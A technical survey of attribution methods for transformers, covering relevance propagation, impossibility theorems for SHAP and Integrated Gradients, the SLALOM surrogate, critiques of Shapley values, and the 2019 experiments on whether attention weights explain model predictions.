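AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a newer and faster version of relevance propagation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes it as a single backward pass that computes something like gradient times input, with modified gradients at the attention, normalisation and non-linear steps. The two methods are similar because gradient times input is itself a form of relevance propagation, with its own implicit rules for dividing relevance, as *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows.

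Conservation only partly narrows the choice of rules. Multiplying the output of the three-word model by each attention weight gives −0.18, −0.09 and −0.03. These scores sum to −0.3, as conservation requires, but they attribute the bad review to "plot". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore lists the conservation rule among the assumptions a study should report.

### Holding the weights fixed, or explaining them

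Every rule for the attention step divides credit between the value vectors and the weights. The simplest rule treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the value vectors. Under this rule, gradient times input on the three-word model gives the weighted contributions, which, unlike the original scores, sum to the output of −0.3.

Adding a constant to all the raw attention scores also no longer changes the attribution scores. In a deep model, holding the layer normalisation and the non-linear steps fixed as well makes the output a linear function of the input embeddings. Apart from constant terms, the output then splits exactly into one contribution per token.

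When attention weights are held fixed, a word gets no credit for steering attention. In the Aunt Sally text from Kamath and colleagues, the final "Aunt" supplied the query for an aunt's name, which made the heads attend to the earlier "Sally". An explanation with fixed weights leaves out this part of the influence of "Aunt" and gives the credit to the vector that the heads copied from the position of "Sally".

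The query-key attributions that Kamath and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2025 address this gap by explaining the raw attention scores. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that stand for recognisable things such as "a name" or "an aunt or uncle". Let $x_a$ be the features at the receiving position and $y_b$ those at the supplying position. With the normalisation held fixed, queries and keys are linear in these features, and the raw score splits into one term for each pair:

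$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d} = \sum_a \sum_b \frac{(W_q x_a)\cdot(W_k y_b)}{\sqrt d}.$$

A large term means that the head matches feature $a$ with feature $b$ and that both are present. Each term depends on both positions and can't be assigned to a single word, so the result is a list of matching pairs rather than a score for each word.

A raw score does not determine an attention weight by itself, because the softmax also depends on the scores of all other tokens. Suppose a text also mentions a Peter. A match between two name features adds 2 to the raw scores of both "Sally" and "Peter", and a match between two aunt features adds 3 to "Sally" alone. "Sally" then gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as "Peter". The name match increases the attention to both names relative to other words, but it does not change the ratio between them. The feature pair that explains the attention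 to "Sally" therefore depends on which token "Sally" is compared with, much as an attribution score depends on its reference input.

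## Proofs about the limits of attribution scores

Researchers often judge attention weights by comparing them with LIME, SHAP or gradient scores. Lopardo and colleagues did this with LIME, and Abnar and Zuidema with gradients. A low correlation is evidence against attention only if the other score is reliable, and since 2020 several proofs have shown limits to how reliable such scores can be. One of these proofs concerns transformers in particular, because of how the softmax averages.

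### Scores as forecasts

An input can have a positive SHAP score even when raising it would lower the output, though many people read a positive score as a forecast that raising the input will raise the output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show this with a single variable in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose a model rates people by $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed in the population with mean 0 and variance 1. The average rating is then 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets a rating of 2, so the SHAP score of $x$ for that person is +2. But the curve peaks at $x = 1$, so any change to $x$ would lower the rating.

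Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. Linearity, as they define it, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must then get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which have both properties, but not LIME.

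The questions at issue are about how the output responds to a small change in one input, and Bilodeau and colleagues discuss two of them in detail. The first is recourse, which is about whether to raise or lower an input, as when a loan applicant asks if a higher credit score would help. The second is about spurious features, and whether the output responds at all to an input such as a watermark on an X-ray.

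A user who sees only the scores has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets one half for each, and other ways of guessing also give a sum of 1. With a complete and linear method, no rule for reading the scores can beat that:

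$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A model with one input is enough to show the idea of the proof. With a single reference input $x'$, completeness means that the score must equal $f(x) - f(x')$. The following four models use $x' = 0$ and $x = 1$. In each, straight lines connect the listed points and continue beyond them.

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 | Score |
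|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | rising | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | flat | +1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | falling | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | rising | −1 |

Three different behaviours get the same score, while the first and last models get opposite scores despite being identical near the input. In general, we can fix any behaviour near the input and then change the function elsewhere to give the score any value we like. For a model with many inputs, we let the output depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case. The proof requires some reference inputs outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as most neural networks are.

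Both probabilities are worst cases over all models that show the behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but doesn't imply that SHAP misleads users half the time on the networks people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that failures are common. The first is a calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these functions. This requires a condition they omit, such as that the reference inputs average 0. With $n = 2$ and a single reference input of 0.9, which their wording allows, the sign is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. With a reference that close to the input, the score is roughly a local measurement, so the sign errors come from distant references.

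The second is an experiment on eight datasets, with ten neural networks for each, none of them a transformer. The correct answers came from moving one input by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets, though each question there concerned a single pixel.

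Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in the ten pixels of a watermark can move the output by more than 1 per cent. With about 20,000 runs, the test has an over 90 per cent chance of detecting a model that responds this much, and it never gives a false positive. For one pixel, their formula requires five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together.

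Text differs from these cases because a word is usually either present or absent, while the theorem is about inputs that vary continuously. If a model uses only one word, completeness makes that word's score equal to the effect of deleting it, and the construction in the table no longer works. But the problem returns if the model uses two words. The Shapley value of the first word is then the average of its effect alone and its effect next to the second word. Since its effect alone can be anything, a score of 0 is compatible with any deletion effect.

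In the three-word review, "plot" has a Shapley value of −0.06, yet deleting it lowers the model's output by 0.45. Running the model once more without the word measures the effect of deleting it.

### A sequence that repeats one word

The sums of word scores in LIME and SHAP also imply a forecast, that removing a word lowers the output by its score. An additive model makes this forecast for every text with a single formula:

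$$F = b + \sum_i w(t_i),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w(t_i)$ is the weight of the $i$-th token. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer cannot have this form, even if a token's weight may depend on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on nothing but the first token.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. All copies have the same embedding, and therefore the same key and value vector $v$. Their raw scores are equal, so the softmax gives each of the $k$ copies a weight of $1/k$, and the head's output is

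$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v .$$

The number of copies cancels out, so the rest of the layer receives the same input and produces the same output whatever the length of the text. Each position then passes the same vector to the next layer, where the argument applies again. The argument also applies to every head separately. In an additive model, each extra "perfect" adds $w$ to the output, so the additive model can match the transformer at every length only if $w$ is zero.

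### What the proof leaves out

The transformer in the proof has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Real models include them, so copies of a word at different positions are not identical. The proof also treats the special token at the start of BERT's input as an ordinary token, although real inputs contain it exactly once.

The start token makes the output depend on length. Suppose it has the same raw score as "perfect" but a push of 0, while "perfect" has a push of +3. One, two and three copies of "perfect" then give outputs of 1.5, 2 and 2.25, which level off instead of rising by equal steps. The attention on the start token also falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and dividing each output by this weight gives 3, 6 and 9, as an additive model requires. A later part of the network could approximate this division.

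Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that positional embeddings could in theory let a network recover the length, but argue that realistic networks cannot undo the softmax because there are far more possible texts than input-output pairs a network could store. But undoing the softmax takes a division, which doesn't require memorising an answer for each text. The proof therefore identifies a difficulty for real transformers, and experiments are needed to show whether training overcomes it.

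Leemann and colleagues tested this with a vocabulary of ten words. "Perfect", "best" and "good" had weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, "worst", "bad" and "ok" had weights of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.6, and four neutral words had a weight of 0. They generated texts of about 15 words and drew each label at random, with log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a positive and a negative label) equal to the sum of the weights. An additive model therefore describes these data perfectly.

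An ordinary fully connected network learned the rule well. When Leemann and colleagues gave it texts that repeated "perfect", its output rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their usual positional embeddings, gave almost the same output at every length, and adding layers did not help. This is the best evidence that the difficulty occurs in practice, at least for small models trained on this task.

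They also computed SHAP scores for the repeated word, which should be 1.5 per copy under the rule that generated the data. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. They consider this a failure to recover the rule, which matters to scientists who use explanations to learn about their data. However, the scores are reasonable descriptions of the transformers, which had not learned the rule. If $k$ identical words share an output that hardly changes with length, each must get about $1/k$ of it.

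The proof does not extend to methods that replace words instead of deleting them, because its contradiction comes from comparing texts of different lengths, and replacement keeps the length constant. For example, if a head gives each of three positions a weight of 1/3 regardless of the words there, and the placeholder has a push of 0, then replacing a word always changes the output by a third of that word's push. This transformer is therefore additive for every combination of replaced words. If the raw scores differ, additivity usually fails under replacement too, as the placeholder version of the three-word review showed, but because of the model's particular weights rather than its architecture.

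A second gap is that the theorem rules out a single additive formula for every possible input, whereas LIME fits a new formula around each input. Such a formula can be accurate locally, just as a tangent can closely approximate a curve near one point. In a long text, where deleting a few words hardly changes the softmax total, an additive surrogate can be accurate. Its accuracy for a given model has to be measured.

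### SLALOM, a surrogate with two scores per word

To replace the additive surrogate, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). It gives each token a value $u_i$, which is the output for a text that contains nothing else, and an importance $s_i$, which determines its share when other tokens are present:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} .$$

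SLALOM has the same form as a single attention head, where a token's value is its push on the output and its importance is the raw attention score. But the shares $\alpha_i$ may not match any attention weights inside a deep model, because SLALOM is fitted only to the model's outputs.

The three-word classifier follows the formula exactly, so its scores are easy to recover. The one-word reviews "plot", "dull" and "charming" give values of 0, −2 and +3. "Plot" and "dull" together give −0.67, so "plot" must have twice the weight of "dull". "Dull" and "charming" together give −0.75, so "dull" must have three times the weight of "charming". These five outputs are enough to predict the other two, +0.43 for "plot" and "charming" and −0.30 for the full review. In general, $n$ different words need $2n - 1$ runs if the model has this form. Leemann and colleagues use more in practice because the minimal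 method is numerically unstable.

They also combine the two scores into one, $u_i \exp(s_i)$, which ranks words by weighted contribution. They derive it as the effect of making a word slightly less present, but that effect is $\alpha_i(u_i - F)$, which is proportional to the combined score only when the output $F$ is zero. In the three-word review, the combined score for "plot" is 0, while the true effect is +0.18.

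On the ten-word data, SLALOM described the trained transformers better than a linear model did for all twelve combinations of model type and depth. It reduced squared error by between 11 per cent, for a two-layer GPT-2, and 72 per cent, for a one-layer BERT. A four-layer BERT, for example, gave "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same output of 2.5, "worst" −2.6, and "worst perfect" 0.0. An additive model in which a second "perfect" adds nothing has to predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM averages the values for "worst" and "perfect" and predicts −0.05.

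Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each method's scores to predict how the output would change. The more accurate of two SLALOM versions had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next-best method, a form of relevance propagation. Some of this gain may arise because this version is fitted to copies of the same review with up to five random tokens removed, which is very close to the test.

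The advantage disappears when only the ranking of words by importance counts. An insertion test adds tokens to a text in order of importance, and a good ranking gets a low score. On film reviews, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032. (The paper's caption mistakenly calls this a deletion test.) In the actual deletion test, where high scores are good, the best SLALOM version averaged 0.866 and SHAP 0.868. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 and the better SLALOM version 0.801. Integrated Gradients and plain gradients did very badly on the film reviews, at 0.172 and 0.156.

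SHAP can therefore rank words well even where its scores are poor predictions. This matters for comparisons with attention weights, because most of them use rank correlation, which depends only on the order.

It is also unclear how much of SLALOM's success comes from imitating attention. Leemann and colleagues applied it to a feed-forward network without attention, and it still beat SHAP in the deletion test, by 0.960 to 0.802. They put this down to SLALOM's flexibility. A surrogate with two numbers per word can fit more than one with a single number, whatever the model's architecture.

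The values and the importances appear to measure different things. Across three models trained on film reviews, the values had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a score based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, while the importances had a correlation of 0.34. The importances were only slightly better at picking out the words that people had marked as decisive in restaurant reviews (0.724 against 0.716, where 0.5 is chance).

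Leemann and colleagues also used SLALOM to look for weaknesses in a BERT sentiment model. The words with high importance and strongly negative values included "anyway", "somehow", "maybe" and "surprised", none of which is a complaint. With four small edits, such as adding some of these words, they changed the model's classification of a review from positive to negative while keeping the review's meaning. This is only one review, but the evidence is useful because they used the scores to predict a change in the model's behaviour and then observed it.

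### The dispute over what SHAP should pay for

Other objections concern the payoff function. Kumar and colleagues argue that its marginal and conditional versions each have a serious flaw, making the choice between them a "catch-22".

The marginal version runs the model on inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third column with values from other rows breaks this relationship and produces inputs the model has not learned to handle. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real inputs but not on the unusual ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations looked fair.

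The conditional version avoids these inputs but can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as it did with "plodding" when the model used only "dull". The scores also depend on how many features are counted as players. Suppose a model outputs 6 when $A$ and $B$ are both known, and 0 on average otherwise. Each gets a score of 3. If we add a feature $C$ that is always identical to $B$, the score of $A$ rises to 4 and $B$ and $C$ get 1 each, even though every prediction stays the same. If $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give $B$ different scores because only one of them included $C$.

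Kumar and colleagues mention a repair proposed by Frye and colleagues, which considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. If $C$ is known to follow from $B$, then $C$ gets no credit and doesn't change the other scores. But the explanation depends on causal knowledge that the user may not have.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* and related papers make a more radical criticism, based on logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no variables, there are functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant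 ones.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features that can each be 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. Feature 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant by their definition. With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 if only feature 1 is known and 1.25 if only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore raises the expected output by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 when added first and doesn't change it when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

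The arithmetic is correct, and a reader would indeed take these scores to mean that feature 1 did not matter. But the scores measure how much learning a feature changes the expected output on average, and opposite effects can cancel in that average. Feature 2 is irrelevant only when feature 1 equals 1, and the payoff function also covers cases where feature 1 is unknown. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, so anyone who rejects this standard can accept the example and keep SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous functions with the same pattern, so it is not limited to yes-or-no inputs.

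These critics have since changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, instead put the blame on the payoff functions alone, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same view. The repair is a payoff function modelled on voting power:

$$p(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

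In the two-feature example, feature 1 now gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. A feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so the known counterexamples no longer apply.

The new function has its own drawbacks. If we apply it to the three-word review and let words be only present or absent, "dull" alone guarantees a negative output, so it scores 1 and the other two words score 0. This removes the odd score for "plot", but the scores no longer show that "charming" pushed the output the other way. The new function also doesn't resolve the objection about unrealistic inputs, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible input, including those that never occur. The critics' software can check the guarantee on a sample of inputs instead, but then the result depends on the sample.

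Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. They conclude that the two are essentially uncorrelated, but the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. The comparison included no transformers, and it cannot show which method is right because the two payoff functions measure different things.

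When comparing attribution scores with attention weights, it helps to check which conclusions still hold under a different payoff function. In the three-word review, the voting-style scores and all the earlier methods rank "dull" first, so none of them supports the attention weights, which rank "plot" first. A disagreement with the attention weights over the order of "plot" and "charming" would mean little, because leave-one-out and Shapley values order those two words differently.

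## Experiments that change attention weights

Comparing attention weights with attribution scores does not show how much the output depends on the weights. A more direct approach is to change the weights inside a trained model and observe the effect on the output. Three papers from 2019 took this approach and started the dispute over attention as explanation. They studied recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language work. Their numerical results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still cite the papers in discussions of transformers.

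A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. Most of the networks in these experiments read in both directions, so the vector at each word depends on the whole text. A single attention step then averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. This is the design of the three-word classifier, except that here the vector at "plot" already contains information about "dull" and "charming".

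### Correlation, shuffling and search

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. In the three-word review, attention ranks the words "plot", "dull", "charming", while ranking them by the size of their weighted contributions gives "dull", "charming", "plot". The two rankings agree on one pair out of three, so tau is 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33.

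Jain and Wallace ran the test on a recurrent network and on a much simpler one that processes each word separately before averaging.

| Task and class | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and gradient, simple averaging | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Sports posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital notes, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
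| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank about 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the averaging network, they agree on about 85 per cent. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer causes the difference, because it mixes words before the attention step. The heat map still shows each weight as belonging to a single word. Some of the agreement in the averaging network is automatic, because the attention weight is a factor of the gradient in a one-layer model.

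Jain and Wallace did not pass gradients through the attention step, so the gradient scores left out each word's effect on the attention weights. They defended this choice by arguing that the natural question about a heat map is how much a word matters given the attention it received. Leave-one-out scores include the effect on attention, because the network recomputes the weights for the shortened text, but they correlated with attention about as weakly as the gradient scores did.

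Jain and Wallace also considered whether unimportant words explained the low correlation. A long text contains many words that hardly matter, and their order is close to random in any ranking, which pulls tau towards zero. But this noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and on most datasets that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out. They still left open that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

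For the second test, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for the weights most different from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many texts, these weights were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals.

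Jain and Wallace's main example is a negative review in which "waste" receives much of the attention and the model gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. Their search moved the attention to words such as "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

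Shuffling the attention weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The output is a probability close to zero, where a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. A fall from 0.010 to 0.004, for example, cuts the odds of a positive review by a factor of two and a half. Some of the model's apparent insensitivity to attention may therefore come from measuring confident predictions on a probability scale.

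The one clear exception was when the model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the output a great deal, and the search found few alternatives. Jain and Wallace think this is because a handful of words in such notes are decisive, so the prediction fails if the model stops attending to them. In most other texts, many words support the same prediction, and the model can average almost any of them.

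### Setting weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter most to the layers after the attention step. This is a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the rest of the model. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

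Serrano and Smith first compared removing the largest weight with removing a random one. Removing the largest nearly always had the bigger effect, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close in size. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same. In the great majority of texts, removing the largest weight did not change the predicted class. This surprised them, because many of the models spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

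Serrano and Smith report that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Kadem and Zheng summarise these results more dramatically, writing that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

Their second test removed attention weights one at a time until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking the weights by size, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient, along with a random order.

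The three-word review shows how the two removal orders can differ. Removing words in order of attention weight takes out "plot" first, which leaves the output negative at −0.75, and then "dull", which raises it to +3. The gradient order starts with "dull", because the gradient with respect to a weight depends on the word's push. Removing "dull" alone raises the output to +0.43 and reverses the verdict.

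Serrano and Smith tested 16 models that mix information between words or sentences before the last attention step. In every model, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer in more than half of the texts. The attention order usually beat the random one. Gradients have an advantage in this test because they estimate the effect of changing a weight, which is what the test measures. But a heat map of attention weights implies the same kind of ranking, and gradients from the same model gave a better one.

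Many predictions changed only after removing a large share of the weights, sometimes from texts of several hundred words. The amount of mixing before the attention step strongly affected how soon predictions changed. They changed much sooner in models where each vector could draw only on its two neighbours on either side than in recurrent models, and sooner still in models without any mixing. In the models without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better, but the product of the two often ranked them better still.

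This also helps explain the shuffling results. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread the evidence so evenly that all three positions in the review have a push of −0.3. Then every set of attention weights gives an output of −0.3, and no heat map of the weights can show which word the evidence came from.

### Weights that a model could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text independently of those parameters, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Their search was also almost guaranteed to succeed, because the model reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens in their data, to one number, and a great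 many sets of weights can give the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model, and that several explanations could each be sufficient. If several were sufficient, they thought the model should highlight all of them.

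Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a model that does not need it.

Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were similar across models on film-review sentences, but varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. Because ordinary models already varied this much on those notes, the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable.

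For their main experiment, they trained entire models to give the same predictions as an original model while attending to different words, so a single set of parameters now had to work for every text. The table shows the best F1 score among models whose attention weights differed from the originals by at least 0.4 on average, where the maximum possible difference is 0.69.

| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Trained to attend differently | Distance from original weights |
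|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Whole models can therefore learn different attention weights with little or no loss of accuracy. The distances are smaller than those found by the text-by-text search, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. But the basic finding held up, and they wrote that it should make researchers hesitate to look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

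They then tested whether the weights contain useful information about words by training a simple network that sees each word in isolation and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
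| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary and measure something about the importance of words. That is a reasonable conclusion about which words tend to be informative for a task, but the result does not show which words the recurrent model used for a particular prediction.

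The last row supports both sides. On full film reviews, the model trained to attend differently had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simple network performed worse with that model's weights than with equal weights. Most likely, the model's recurrent layer carried evidence from the informative words to other positions, where the attention step collected it. Such a model does use the displayed weights, but a reader relying on them would look for its evidence in the wrong places. More generally, developers can train models so that attention weights, LIME or SHAP hide inputs that the models rely on.

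### Agreement between methods

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) challenged the correlations that Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing two years earlier. They argue that agreement between methods cannot test faithfulness, because the method used for comparison may itself be wrong. Several rankings of the same words may also be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, there is no reason to rank either word first.

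They used LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to compute scores for 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average tau between these methods was 0.43 on a recurrent network and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, for instance, ranked the words of film-review sentences very similarly on the recurrent network (0.87) but hardly agreed on the transformer (0.05).

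Attention's average tau with the other methods was 0.18 on the recurrent network and 0.17 on DistilBERT, where Neely and colleagues used attention rollout. Attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. Rejecting attention for its low correlations would therefore mean rejecting nearly every method on DistilBERT.

The objection is weaker against leave-one-out than against the other measures. A leave-one-out score is found by deleting a word and running the model again, so it correctly measures the effect of that deletion, even if shortened texts are unusual inputs. A tau of 0.34 between attention and leave-one-out shows that attention predicts the effects of deleting words rather poorly. Whether deletion is the right definition of importance is a separate question, and Neely and colleagues recommend answering it with tests designed for the purpose.

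### From recurrent networks to transformers

Serrano and Smith found attention least informative in models that mix information from across the whole text before the attention step. The same problem applies to transformers, because every layer after the first works on vectors that are already mixed. Brunner and colleagues report that by BERT's last layer, the original token accounts for only about a tenth of the information at its position.

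The finding that attention weights hardly matter does not carry over easily from recurrent networks to transformers. In a recurrent network, the recurrent layer has already combined information from the words, so attention adds little. In a transformer, attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Neely and colleagues saw this difference when they compared the accuracies of models with learned weights and models with equal weights.

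| Task | Recurrent, equal | Recurrent, learned | DistilBERT, equal | DistilBERT, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.599 | 0.779 |
| The same, image captions (SNLI) | 0.804 | 0.807 | 0.770 | 0.871 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.888 |
| Full film reviews | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.842 |

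On MNLI, DistilBERT scored 18 percentage points lower with equal weights, while the recurrent network scored less than one point lower. Part of DistilBERT's drop may have occurred because it had learned its other parameters alongside unequal weights before this training began. On film reviews, even DistilBERT dropped by no more than two points. This difference between tasks still makes sense, because comparing two sentences, as MNLI requires, involves matching particular words, while a film review contains many words that express the same sentiment.

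Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts an objection by Vashishth and colleagues that the 2019 papers had all tested a single type of task and that attention explains more in others. Jain and Wallace had also tested question answering and sentence pairs, so the objection is not quite fair to them. But one of their question-answering examples shows why the task matters. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The search moved the attention from Sandra's "garden" to John's, and the answer stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter found such cases unsurprising, because the attention had only moved to another copy of the correct answer.

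Large accuracy losses with equal weights show that a transformer needs its attention weights as a whole, but not that each weight measures a token's importance, or even that each head is necessary. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little.

Kadem and Zheng point out that removing one head at a time can underestimate a head's importance, because another head may do the same job. The removal method also affects the result. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some researchers replace the output with its average over many texts.

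### Transformers that match brackets

Bracket matching is a simple enough task that researchers can work out what the attention weights ought to look like. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on sequences in which every bracket must close in the right order, so that "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Which closing bracket may come next depends on the last unmatched opening bracket. An obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that do so.

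Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with equal attention to every token. In the sequence "[()", the pair "()" is complete and does not affect what may follow. If the value vectors of "(" and ")" are exact opposites, they cancel in the average, leaving the vectors of "[" and a start marker. Averaging divides by the number of tokens, so the resulting vector is shorter in a long sequence, but layer normalisation restores its length. A later network can then identify the open brackets from it.

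This cancellation is an instance of a more general rule. If the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, then, apart from some special cases, a model can predict perfectly at every length only if the weighted contributions of matching brackets cancel. Many combinations of attention weights and value vectors meet this condition, so it constrains the attention pattern little. In practice, models with fixed, equal attention weights reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

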